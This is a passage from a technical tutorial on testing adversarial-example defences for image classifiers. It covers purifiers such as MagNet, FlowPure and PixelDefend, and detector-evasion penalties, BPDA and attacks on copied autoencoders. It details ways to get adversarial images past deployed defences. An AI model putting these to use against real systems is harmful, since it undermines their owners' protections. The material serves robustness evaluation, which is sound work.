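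Lu and colleagues think the attack works because it drops unnecessary changes to unimportant pixels. That is plausible, but concentrating the change on fewer pixels does not always help. In the two-pixel example, a strong L1 penalty puts the whole change on the second pixel, as (0, 0.25), because that pixel affects the margin more. The toy purifier then erases all of it. If the purifier reset the first pixel instead, the same change would survive and the attack would succeed at κ = 0, where CW fails. The tester therefore needs to try both attacks, since neither is stronger against every purifier.

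The experiments with improved versions of MagNet are stronger evidence against relying on blind CW tests. Lu and colleagues enlarged the autoencoder's layers from 3 filters to 256. MagNet then resisted CW better on both datasets, but the elastic-net attack's best success rate rose from 90.2% to 94.3% on MNIST and from 79.8% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10. A designer who tuned MagNet against blind CW alone would therefore have chosen the version that was weaker against the elastic-net attack. Adding the two divergence detectors on MNIST helped against both attacks, though the elastic-net attack still succeeded on 55.6% of images.

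Lu and colleagues could not reproduce even MagNet's published CW results when they trained it themselves. Their version let through 52% of CW's CIFAR-10 examples at the worst κ, compared with less than 20% for Meng and Chen's original.

### FlowPure, a purifier trained on CW examples

MagNet's designers chose not to train it on adversarial examples. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) does train its purifier on adversarial examples, to reverse a particular attack.

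FlowPure is a continuous normalizing flow, a network v(x, t) that gives each image a direction and speed of movement at every time t from 0 to 1. Training uses pairs of an adversarial image x' and its clean original x. The method mixes the two as x_t = (1 − t)x' + tx, with t drawn at random, and minimises:

‖v(x_t, t) − (x − x')‖²

Since x − x' = −δ, the network learns to predict the attacker's change with its sign reversed. To purify an image, FlowPure takes ten steps and adds a tenth of the network's prediction at each one. If the predictions were perfect, ten steps of −δ/10 would restore the original.

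Collaert and colleagues trained three versions:

- **FlowPure-PGD** learned from PGD examples with L∞ limits between 0 and 0.05.
- **FlowPure-CW** learned from CW examples with random settings: 1 to 50 iterations, c from 0 to 2, κ from 0 to 1 and a learning rate from 0 to 0.2. To save time, they used a single c for each example instead of searching.
- **FlowPure-Gauss** never saw an attack. It learned to turn random noise into images, and it purifies by mixing some noise into the input and then removing it.

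The comparison also included four purifiers based on diffusion models. DiffPure and ADBM add noise to the image and then remove it, GDMP does the same while keeping the result close to the input, and LM adjusts the image to make it more probable. Without a purifier, the classifier was 95.81% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 0.04% under PGD and 0.00% under CW.

The blind attacks in the table target that classifier. The last two columns show attacks through the purifier. BPDA approximates the purifier's gradient, and DiffHammer is a stronger attack designed for diffusion purifiers. Where a purifier is random, the first figure is the average accuracy in per cent, and the second is the accuracy when an image is counted as correct only if it is classified correctly all ten times it is submitted.

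| Purifier | Clean | Blind PGD | Blind CW | BPDA | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.99 / 73.69 | 89.10 / 72.25 | 89.82 / 73.76 | 71.74 / 41.40 | 40.64 / 17.70 |
| GDMP | 92.41 / 80.81 | 91.48 / 78.67 | 92.37 / 80.59 | 73.23 / 47.46 | 33.78 / 14.90 |
| LM | 82.94 / 65.03 | 67.61 / 44.86 | 78.70 / 56.20 | 50.96 / 24.86 | 12.55 / 4.82 |
| ADBM | 91.93 / 78.77 | 89.08 / 72.59 | 90.25 / 74.86 | 65.25 / 36.26 | 32.35 / 13.15 |
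| FlowPure-PGD | 96.00 | 92.23 | 91.45 | 13.34 | 1.17 |
| FlowPure-CW | 95.96 | 87.33 | 94.36 | 23.43 | 1.11 |
| FlowPure-Gauss | 89.60 / 74.59 | 88.81 / 72.79 | 89.44 / 74.31 | 73.95 / 46.09 | 43.12 / 21.87 |

FlowPure-CW has the best result against blind CW, at 94.36%, and about the worst against DiffHammer, at 1.11%. The purifier is deterministic, so an attacker who knows about it faces no random noise.

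Some of the gap between those two columns comes from the attacks themselves. The CW runs used κ = 0 and only 50 iterations for each c, and CW minimises L2 distortion. DiffHammer uses a fixed L∞ limit of 8/255, which allows an L2 distortion of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. The blind PGD runs had the same limit, so PGD is the fairer comparison. Most of the gap remains between blind PGD and DiffHammer, with DiffPure falling from 89.10% to 40.64% and FlowPure-CW from 87.33% to 1.11%.

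The blind CW column adds little to the clean one. The attack costs DiffPure 0.17 points, FlowPure-Gauss 0.16 and GDMP 0.04. For these purifiers, a blind CW test at κ = 0 mostly measures how much accuracy the purifier loses on ordinary images. Collaert and colleagues' results for DiffPure at different noise levels show how misleading this can be:

| Steps of noise added | Clean | Blind CW | DiffHammer |
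|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93.51 | 93.24 | 17.83 |
| 80 | 91.61 | 91.31 | 35.25 |
| 100 | 89.97 | 89.79 | 39.74 |
| 130 | 86.95 | 87.03 | 41.76 |
| 150 | 85.14 | 85.06 | 41.74 |

Using less noise improves the purifier's score against blind CW but makes its score against DiffHammer much worse. Choosing the noise level by the blind test would mean picking 50 steps, the least robust setting in the table.

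FlowPure-CW's strength also depends on the attacker using CW or a similar attack. Collaert and colleagues also ran the four parts of AutoAttack blind. With L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, FlowPure-CW kept 93.77% accuracy against FAB and 85.34% against Square Attack, but only 51.84% against APGD and 46.66% against its targeted version. DiffPure kept at least 89% against all four. FAB, like CW, is a minimum-distortion attack, while APGD is a fixed-budget one, which probably explains much of the difference. FlowPure-PGD did even worse against the two L2 APGD attacks, at 16.40% and 10.00%.

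The results on CIFAR-100 follow the same pattern. FlowPure-CW kept 75.51% accuracy against blind CW, compared with DiffPure's 60.78%. But FlowPure-CW kept only 28.67% against blind PGD and 0.26% against DiffHammer.

### Whether the blind attacker is realistic

Collaert and colleagues consider the blind setting more important. More and more systems use openly available models, so an attacker can download the classifier and prepare images without touching the deployed system. They argue that real attackers usually interact with that system very little and may never learn that it has a purifier. They also note that every purifier they tested failed when the attacker had full knowledge, and conclude that full-knowledge tests should not be the main benchmark.

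I would separate the claim about attackers from the conclusion about benchmarks.

 

The claim may well be true, at least for now. But if every purifier fails a test, the test may simply be too hard for any of them.

Carlini and Wagner object that attackers who lack the purifier's weights can do better than attacking the classifier alone. They trained their own copies of MagNet, attacked those, and got past the real one at least 99% of the time. An attacker needs to know a defence's design to train copies of it, but designers usually publish it, and Collaert and colleagues have released FlowPure's code. Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers attack the complete defence before claiming robustness.

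The blind setting can also favour the defender when the purifier has trained on the attack it faces. FlowPure-CW trains on CW examples made for the same classifier it protects and is then tested against CW, which does not account for the purifier. The APGD results show how much robustness the defender loses when the attack differs from the one used in training.

A blind attacker can still prepare for common image processing, such as the compression and resizing that websites apply to uploaded pictures. Lin and colleagues included such attacks in their tests of AI agents. None of these attackers knew which defence the agent had. In one test, the agent answered questions about photographs that had been JPEG-compressed at quality 20. Its accuracy was 66.9% when the attacks allowed for qualities of 60 to 95, and fell to 57.1% when the researchers added an attack that allowed for 10 to 95.

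Lin and colleagues also measured how much their blind results depended on the attacker not knowing about the purifier. On shop pages, accuracy with JPEG compression at quality 60 was 40.0% against blind attacks and 8.3% against attacks through the defence. With a diffusion purifier, it fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. The blind test ranked these two defences correctly, but it could not distinguish the diffusion purifier from a version with more noise, which scored 89.2% against blind attacks and 80.8% against attacks through the defence. Lin and colleagues treat the blind attacker as the main threat, but they conclude that a purifier has to withstand attackers who know about it.

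### What a blind result supports

A blind attack that succeeds is as conclusive as any other, so the blind test is a good one to run first. A purifier that fails it needs no further testing. If the purifier is random, the tester should repeat the purification, because a single mistake may be due to chance.

A failed blind attack supports only the claim that this attack, with these settings, does not get past the purifier when the attacker prepares it on the classifier alone. That can matter to someone who expects mostly ready-made attacks. It does not estimate robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence, and the results for DiffPure and MagNet show that it can even rank two versions of a purifier in the wrong order.

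The tester can make the claim somewhat broader at little cost:

- Raise κ from 0 in small steps, until the attack starts failing on the bare classifier or the detectors reject nearly everything, and report the lowest accuracy.
- Add the elastic-net attack and a fixed-budget attack such as APGD, and count an image as correct only if it survives all of them.
- Report the accuracy on clean purified images next to the accuracy under attack.
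- Run the same adversarial examples through a simple alternative, such as JPEG compression or a little random noise, set to cost the same accuracy on clean images. If that does as well as the purifier, the attack was too easy to show any benefit from the purifier's design.

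## Attacking a purifier and classifier together

An attacker who knows the purifier can put it inside the loss, so that the attack favours changes that survive purification:

minimise ‖x' − x‖₂² + c · f(P(x'))

Here f is the margin loss computed from the logits Z(P(x')). The tanh substitution and the search for c work as before. The loss now measures the margin on the purified image, so κ = 0 is enough and the tester does not have to guess how much confidence the purifier will remove.

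The distance term still compares x' with x, because x' is the image that the attacker submits. Measuring from P(x') to x would be a serious mistake. The toy purifier resets the second pixel to 0.5, so the attack could then turn that pixel black without increasing the measured distance.

### The gradient through the purifier

The optimiser needs the gradient of the margin loss with respect to x', the image before purification. By the chain rule, this gradient is J(x')ᵀg, where g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the purified image and J(x') is the matrix of partial derivatives of P's outputs with respect to its inputs. Deep-learning libraries compute this product automatically if P consists of differentiable operations. In practice, the tester defines a model that runs P and then the classifier, and passes it to existing CW code.

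In the two-pixel example, g is (−3, −4). The toy purifier's J keeps the first entry and sets the second to zero, which gives (−3, 0), so the attack does not change the second pixel. The objective's gradient is zero at δ = (1.5c, 0), and the purified margin, 1 − 3δ₁, reaches zero at c = 2/9. The best change is therefore (0.333, 0), with a length of 0.333.

This purifier does help, since it adds two thirds to the distance of 0.2 needed against the bare classifier. The blind attack needed a distance of 0.556, which would wrongly suggest that the purifier nearly triples it.

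The same holds for a blur filter on real images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested a defence that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. The blur undid 80% of blind CW examples at κ = 0, and blind examples needed about three times the distortion to survive it. A convolutional layer can compute this average, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as the network's first layer and ran CW on the longer network. The mean distance to an adversarial example was no higher than without the blur.

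Neural network purifiers can fail in the same way. Gu and Rigazio showed this three years before MagNet, in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014). They trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into the originals. On blind attacks, it cut a convolutional network's error rate from 100% to 2.6%. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network, the average distortion of the adversarial examples fell to 0.038, from 0.095 for the classifier alone. The three other classifiers they tried also became easier to attack. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has blind spots because its training took no account of classification.

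The second network has very close adversarial examples, but it is less certain that it is weaker than the bare classifier. Gu and Rigazio used one value of c for all images, so both figures may be well above the true minimum. If they normalised the distance as Szegedy and colleagues did, 0.095 is an unnormalised L2 distortion of about 2.7. The CW attack later succeeded with a distortion of 1.76 for random targets on another MNIST network.

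### APE-GAN and the guided denoiser

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, trained a purifier, which they call the generator, alongside a second network that learns to tell purified images from clean ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the generator uses two convolutional layers to shrink the image to a quarter of its width and height, and two more layers to enlarge it again. Its training loss has two parts:

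- 0.7 times the mean squared difference between the purified image and the clean original
- 0.3 times a term that falls as the second network becomes more convinced that the purified image is clean

All the adversarial images used to train APE-GAN, Shen and colleagues' purifier, came from the fast gradient sign method. They still reported that it cut the classifier's error rate against CW at κ = 0 from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and to 30.5% on CIFAR-10, where the classifier already got 20.2% of clean images wrong. They called these attacks white-box, but the attacker had access only to the classifier.

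In their 2017 paper on MagNet, Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN. They computed the margin loss on Z(P(x')) and changed nothing else. With random targets, the attack succeeded on all of the first 1,000 test images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The mean distortion was 2.17 on MNIST, compared with 2.04 for the classifier alone, and 0.72 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.43.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that the defences they tested all increase robustness by about 30%. That figure describes APE-GAN poorly, because its increases are 6% on MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10. Even so, an L2 distortion of 0.72 is small on CIFAR-10, at about 3 of the 255 levels per colour value.

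Carlini and Wagner also compared images before and after purification. The adversarial images were 4.3 from the originals on average, and the purified ones were 5.8 away. Faint lines that the attack had drawn became more pronounced, so the generator was amplifying the attacker's change. (The paper doesn't name the dataset, and 4.3 matches neither of its mean distortions for APE-GAN, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.)

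The high-level guided denoiser was a response to a problem with ordinary denoisers. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a network to make each ImageNet picture match its clean original pixel by pixel. Against blind attacks with an L∞ limit of 16/255, it removed over 60% of the pixel error. But the classifier got only 13.8% of the denoised images right, compared with 14.4% without a denoiser. The small remaining error grew from layer to layer inside the classifier.

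They kept the network, which predicts the noise and subtracts it, and changed the training loss to:

‖h(P(x')) − h(x)‖₁

Here h is either the classifier's logits or the output of its last convolutional layer. The denoiser can now leave pixel errors that don't affect the classifier. It won a defence competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, against more than 100 attacks that did not take it into account. Liao and colleagues also claimed robustness to white-box attacks, but they acknowledged in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner would call those attacks oblivious.

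In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) retested the denoiser on ImageNet with an L∞ limit of 2/255. Its accuracy was 75% against attacks on the bare classifier and 0% against an attack on the whole system. They ran PGD on CW's margin loss rather than the CW L2 attack, using Adam to choose the steps and starting from a random point inside the limit.

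The result did not depend on the choice of loss. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD with cross-entropy through the denoiser, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Accuracy was again 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded. Despite both results, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original claim that the denoiser makes a model more robust to white-box attacks.

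A purifier can do better if its training includes the end-to-end attack. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, left the classifier fixed and trained an autoencoder on PGD examples computed through both networks. They compared it with a guided denoiser on MNIST:

| End-to-end attack | Guided denoiser | Adversarially trained autoencoder |
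|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit of 0.3 | 1.3% | 94.8% |
| CW L2 | 0.0% | 82.7% |

The PGD row is good evidence of a difference, although the autoencoder had trained on the same attack with the same settings. The CW row is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues list no distortion limit among their CW settings, and without one, a working attack should reduce any model's accuracy to 0%. The 82.7% is therefore probably the result of an attack that stopped too early, and the 0.0% means little unless we know how large the distortions were.

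### Penalties for a detector

Some defences also reject suspicious inputs. The attacker then needs an x' that the classifier gets wrong after purification and that the detector accepts. If the detector rejects scores D(x') above a threshold τ, the attack can use a second penalty:

minimise ‖x' − x‖₂² + c · f(P(x')) + d · max(D(x') − τ, 0)

The new term is zero once its condition holds, like the margin loss at κ = 0. D has to be a function that gradient descent can follow, and constructing one is most of the work. Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors includes several worked examples, none with a separate purifier.

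If the detector is a neural network, it can become an extra class. Let Z_D(x') be the detector's output, positive for "adversarial". Carlini and Wagner gave the extra class this logit:

(Z_D(x') + 1) · max Z(x')ᵢ

Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 10. If Z_D is 0.2, the extra class gets 12 and wins. If Z_D is −0.2, it gets 8 and loses. CW can then attack the enlarged classifier with its usual loss and a single constant, because any x' that reaches the target class has also passed the detector. (The formula assumes that the largest ordinary logit is positive. If it is negative, the ordering reverses.)

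Another detector estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround x' in the classifier's last hidden layer, and rejects inputs in sparse regions. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty on the negative logarithm of this density, applied only where it exceeded the median for training images. They first ran ordinary CW to find an adversarial example, then ran the attack again from that example with the penalty included, which let them use a different c for each run.

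A third detector uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It classifies each image 30 times and rejects it if the probabilities vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the extra-class method with this measure of variation, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The measure depends on probabilities, so no single c works, just as with the poor candidates for f. They replaced the measure with the sum of the usual margin losses over several networks, each with a fixed dropout pattern. If all of these networks output the target class, the predictions under new patterns are likely to agree too. This attack succeeded on 98% of images.

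| Detector | Method | Dataset | Distortion without detector | Distortion with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that examines the image | Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that examines inner layers | Extra class | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density in the last hidden layer | Cut-off penalty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation under dropout | Summed margin losses | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

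On MNIST, evading the last two detectors required changes large enough that people could begin to see them. The density detector was useless on CIFAR-10 even against blind CW, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals. Dropout raised the CIFAR-10 distortion about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still imperceptible. Of the ten detectors in the study, five added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

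An attack can evade some detectors without a penalty term. One such detector checked for unusual values in the later principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. On MNIST, these components mostly correspond to border pixels, which are almost always black. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector by restricting the attack to the earlier components.

The same approach works on detectors that estimate an image's probability. Uesato and colleagues attacked one based on PixelCNN, an image model that Song and colleagues had also used. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, the detector flagged 99.7% of PGD examples made without taking it into account. When Uesato and colleagues added the image's negative log-probability to the attack's loss, the detector flagged none, and the new adversarial images had higher probabilities than natural ones.

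A weighted sum can still fail against a weak detector. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem called perturbation waste. Suppose the target's logit is still 0.5 below the highest logit, while the detector's score is already 3 below its threshold. A sum without cut-offs rewards lowering the score further, so the attack uses distortion on a condition it has already met. The cut-off in the penalty above removes that reward, but the tester still has to find suitable weights, and the two gradients may point in opposite directions.

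Bryniarski and colleagues propose two versions of PGD that need no weights to balance the classifier's loss against the detector's. The selective version follows the classifier's gradient until the image reaches the target class, then follows the detector's gradient, and switches back whenever the image leaves the target class. The orthogonal version also removes the part of each step that lies along the other gradient. If the classifier's gradient is (3, 4) and the detector's is (1, 0), the step follows (0, 4), which to a first approximation leaves the detector's score unchanged.

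The selective and orthogonal attacks were both tested on a defence that plants easily recognised weaknesses in a CIFAR-10 classifier as bait. Its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate. At the same distortion limit, with a detector that rejected 5% of clean images, the selective attack succeeded 99.8% of the time and the orthogonal attack 100%. The orthogonal attack did much better only at an impractical threshold that rejected half the clean images, where it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the selective attack. The selective attack is easy to add to PGD, so it is a sensible check when a summed penalty fails. Unlike CW, neither attack looks for the smallest change to the image.

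### Attacking copies of MagNet

MagNet combines a purifier with detectors, so a white-box attacker can use both penalties directly. Meng and Chen accepted that this attack would work and claimed robustness only in the grey-box setting. Their grey-box attacker also knows the training data and procedure.

Meng and Chen based the claim on an analogy with secret keys in cryptography. MagNet would train many autoencoders and pick one at random as the purifier for each session or even each image. To make the autoencoders differ, the training loss rewarded each one for departing from the group's average output. The argument depends on their stated assumption that an adversarial example for one autoencoder rarely works on another.

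Their test on CIFAR-10 seemed to support this. They trained eight autoencoders, left out the detectors and ran CW through one autoencoder at a time with κ = 0. Accuracy was about 0% when MagNet used the autoencoder under attack and between 90% and 95% when it used any other. MagNet chooses among the eight at random, so its grey-box accuracy of about 80% is what one would expect if the attack succeeds whenever MagNet picks the autoencoder under attack.

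An attacker can target more than one autoencoder at once. Suppose a defender of the two-pixel system chooses at random between purifier A, which resets the second pixel, and purifier B, which resets the first. The best change against A is (0.333, 0), which B removes, so the defence would have 50% accuracy in a test with that attack. The change (0.333, 0.25) succeeds whichever purifier is chosen. Its length is 0.417, only 25% longer than the best change against A alone.

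Carlini and Wagner did this to MagNet without knowing the real autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own, while the defender had 16 others, and minimised:

‖x' − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ fⱼ(x') + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x') − τⱼ, 0)

Here fⱼ is the margin loss after purification by the attacker's jth autoencoder, and Dⱼ is the score of the jth detector. The attack searched for c and d together and ran for 10,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.01. To allow for differences between the attacker's copies and the real defence, it set κ to 1 and used detector thresholds that rejected 1% of clean images, whereas the defender's rejected only 0.1%. An example that passed the attacker's stricter detectors was more likely to pass the real ones.

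The attack produced the randomly chosen target class for 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. Mean distortions were 2.25 and 0.45, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for the undefended classifiers. Carlini and Wagner had not tuned the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds, so smaller distortions were probably possible. They trained the MagNet models themselves, and for CIFAR-10 they wrote the defence from its description because the published code did not include it.

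Examples made on copies transfer because the copies are trained for the same task on the same data. A change that fools one autoencoder may exploit a quirk of its weights, but a change that fools 32 mostly has to exploit properties they share, which the defender's 16 are likely to share too. A positive κ allows for the small remaining differences between the copies and the defender's autoencoders. In the two-pixel example, if the real purifier keeps only 90% of the first pixel's change, the solution for the copy, (0.333, 0), leaves a margin of 0.1 and fails, but κ = 0.12 on the copy would be enough to succeed.

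Carlini and Wagner used a different number of autoencoders and a different κ than Meng and Chen did, so their result does not separate the effects of the two changes. It does refute the analogy between MagNet's autoencoders and cipher keys, because knowing 32 keys to a good cipher would not help an attacker with another key.

In the ten-detector study, Carlini and Wagner also tested transfer when the attacker has different training data. They split the MNIST training set in half, trained the attacker's model on one half and the defender's on the other, and gave both the same defence, an extra class learned from adversarial examples. CW examples made on the attacker's model fooled the defender's model 98% of the time. Their mean distortion was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same experiment without the defence and 2.26 for a white-box attack on a model with the defence. Most of the extra distortion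 over the white-box attack therefore came from not having the model's weights, and the defence raised the transfer attack's distortion by only 4%. Not having the weights added less distortion against MagNet, probably because the attacker had the real classifier and only had to copy the autoencoders.

A tester who has the purifier's weights should run the white-box attack first, since it usually gives a tighter bound. Attacking copies of the whole defence is useful for testing a designer's claim that keeping the weights secret protects the system. If the white-box attack fails, an attack on copies is unlikely to do better unless problems with the purifier's gradients caused the failure.

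## Purifiers whose gradients are missing or useless

Putting the purifier P inside CW's loss works only if the optimiser can follow a gradient back through it. Some purifiers round the pixel values, paste in patches from other images, or run a long search. CW may then fail to find adversarial examples that lie close to the original image.

### How a purifier hides the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call gradients obfuscated when the design of a defence leaves an attacker without a useful one. They examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018, and found that seven relied on this effect. The gradient can fail in three ways:

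- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong. Rounding and other non-differentiable steps cause them, and so can numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as a purifier that runs a neural network hundreds of times per input. Each step rescales the gradient, which can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

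Rounding in the two-pixel example shows how misleading a missing gradient can be. Suppose the purifier rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Both pixels start at 0.5, so a small change to either one doesn't change the purified image. The gradient through P is zero, only the distance term affects the optimiser, and CW returns the original image at every c. But raising the second pixel by just over 0.125 makes it round up to 0.75, which removes the whole margin of 1. The rounded system therefore has an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.125, compared with 0.2 for the bare classifier, so the purifier has made the system weaker even though CW's failure to find an adversarial example makes it look perfectly robust.

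### BPDA

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, changes one factor of the exact gradient J(x')ᵀg. It keeps g, which comes from the classifier, and replaces J, which comes from the purifier. The tester first picks a differentiable function Q whose output is close to P's. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Run the real purifier and the classifier on x', and compute the loss from Z(P(x')).
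2. Compute g, the gradient of that loss with respect to P(x').
3. Pass g back through Q instead of P, which gives J_Q(x')ᵀg.
4. Add the gradient of the distance term and take a step.

The simplest choice for Q is the identity, Q(x) = x, which is reasonable for many purifiers because they are meant to return an image close to the input. J_Q is then the identity matrix, so the approximate gradient is g itself. The tester computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies it to the unpurified one.

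With the rounding purifier, this moves δ along (3, 4). The attack succeeds when the second pixel passes 0.625, where δ is about (0.094, 0.125) and its length is 0.156. This δ is somewhat longer than necessary, but the attack finds a weakness that it would miss with the exact gradient.

*advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a library with a wrapper that runs a purifier normally but replaces its gradient with another function's. Using the identity function for this takes one line of code. The library also includes the CW L2 attack.

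BPDA can also do worse than the exact gradient where one exists. Against the toy purifier that resets the second pixel, the exact gradient led to a change of length 0.333. BPDA with the identity keeps moving along (3, 4), because its gradient doesn't account for the purifier erasing the second pixel's change. It succeeds only when the first pixel has risen by a third, and by then the full change is (0.333, 0.444), which has length 0.556.

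The purifier-blind attack found the same change at κ = 16/9, but BPDA does not require guessing κ. A distortion from BPDA is still a valid upper bound, but it can be loose. The tester can sometimes tighten it by restoring parts of the original image and keeping each restoration that leaves the system fooled. Here, restoring the second pixel reduces the length to 0.333.

### Why the real purifier has to stay on the forward pass

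Replacing P with Q throughout gives a smooth system to attack, but the attack then stops once Q's output is misclassified, even if P's output is still classified correctly. If Q is the identity, this is the purifier-blind attack, which stops too early. A more accurate Q makes the problem milder. The attack may also exploit quirks of Q that P does not share.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that replacing the purifier on both passes failed against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding than replacing it only on the backward pass. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, a pixel of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. BPDA keeps the real defence on the forward pass, so every iteration measures the true loss. Errors in the gradient slow the attack, so it often needs more iterations, but the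 attacker can still tell whether it has succeeded.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also built a stand-in for thermometer encoding by hand. Each entry of the encoding jumps from 0 to 1 when the pixel passes a threshold, so they replaced the jump with a ramp that starts rising at the threshold. The attack used by the encoding's designers had left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031, but PGD with the ramp's gradient left 0%. When the designers added adversarial training, their attack left 80% and the BPDA attack left 30%. The 30% is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

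If no formula suggests itself, the tester can train a network to imitate P's outputs and use that network's gradient.

### Image transformations

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested several simple purifiers on ImageNet. Bit-depth reduction allows each pixel fewer possible values, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills them in by solving a smoothing problem for each image. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of the last two to their randomness and lack of a derivative. They reported that their best defence stopped 60% of strong grey-box attacks.

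Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked these purifiers with CW's L2 penalty because the original claims were about L2 distortion. For JPEG and bit-depth reduction, they used BPDA with the identity function. For total variance minimisation and quilting, they also averaged the gradient over random draws. At the smallest distortion limit in the original tests, the attack reached its randomly chosen target class every time, and accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0%.

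The paper gives two different figures for that limit. The text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per value, which is an L2 distortion of about 26 on an Inception v3 input, while the summary table gives 0.005, or about 2.6. The smaller figure is probably right, because the text also describes the limit as a normalised distortion of 0.01, and 1% of a typical pixel value is much closer to 0.005 than to 0.05. Even a distortion of 2.6 is nearly three times the distortion from CW for a random target on the undefended network.

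In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) repeated the BPDA attack on 100 ImageNet images, using the larger figure as their limit. After 50 iterations, accuracy was below 5% whether the defence was JPEG, bit-depth reduction or total variance minimisation.

They then designed a purifier to break BPDA's assumption that P(x) is close to x. It compresses the image, then stretches and squeezes it at random over a grid, so that most pixels move. A person or a classifier still recognises the object, but BPDA's identity approximation assigns most of the gradient to the wrong pixels. If a purifier instead inverted the brightness of every pixel, the approximation would give the gradient the wrong sign and move the attack in the wrong direction.

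BPDA with averaged gradients reached its target on only 7% of images against this defence, and accuracy stayed at 58%. Qiu and colleagues then tried a cruder attack, which computed gradients through the random distortion alone and kept generating examples until one also survived the compression. It succeeded on 90% of images after 10,000 rounds, which took almost 20 hours. They consider this too much computation to be practical, and show that repeating the compression step increases it further.

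Attack time is a weak basis for a robustness claim, though. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence is no more robust than another if the only difference is that it takes longer to attack. The result also suggests a better attack than either of the two. Unlike the compression, the distortion has a usable gradient, so a tester could use the identity for the compression only and the real gradient for the rest. In general, BPDA should replace as little of the purifier as possible.

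### PixelDefend

PixelDefend, the purifier by Song and colleagues, makes an image more probable according to PixelCNN. This image model goes through a picture row by row and, for each colour value, gives the probability of all 256 levels based on the values before it. PixelDefend follows the same order and replaces each value with the most probable level within 16 of the input's (on CIFAR-10). *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares it to MagNet, with a single model serving as both detector and reformer.

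Song and colleagues mostly tested PixelDefend with attacks that didn't account for the purifier. On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary classifier and an L∞ limit of 8 levels, accuracy was 85% on clean images, 78% under CW and 46% under an iterative attack similar to PGD. The 78% is a poor measure of CW's strength because they clipped its finished examples to the L∞ limit, so the 46% is the better baseline for judging other attacks.

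Song and colleagues also tried an end-to-end attack by writing out the whole purification process as one very deep network. The gradient vanished, and after about ten hours of computing, the 100 images the attack produced were identical to the originals. They took this as one reason to think that adversarial examples for the full system were hard to find. Their other reasons were that gradient-based optimisation usually failed to make an image more probable under PixelCNN, and that PixelCNN and the classifier were trained separately, so a change that fools one is unlikely to fool the other.

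None of these reasons is strong. An attack that returns its input unchanged hasn't searched for an adversarial example. The other two reasons would matter if the attacker had to produce a probable image, as with a detector that rejects improbable ones. But PixelDefend accepts every input, so the attacker only needs the classifier to misclassify the purified image.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA to avoid backpropagating through the deep network. This approximation suits PixelDefend because the purifier never moves a value by more than 16 levels, so its output stays fairly close to its input. They ran PGD rather than CW because the claim was about L∞ distortion, and reduced accuracy from 46% to 9% at the same distortion limit. They used a newer version of PixelCNN, so the purifier was not exactly the original. Combining PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier was no more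 robust than using that classifier alone.

### Defense-GAN's search

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator G to turn a short list of random numbers, z, into an image that a second network cannot tell from a real one. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, use such a generator as a purifier. For an input x', Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises:

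‖G(z) − x'‖₂²

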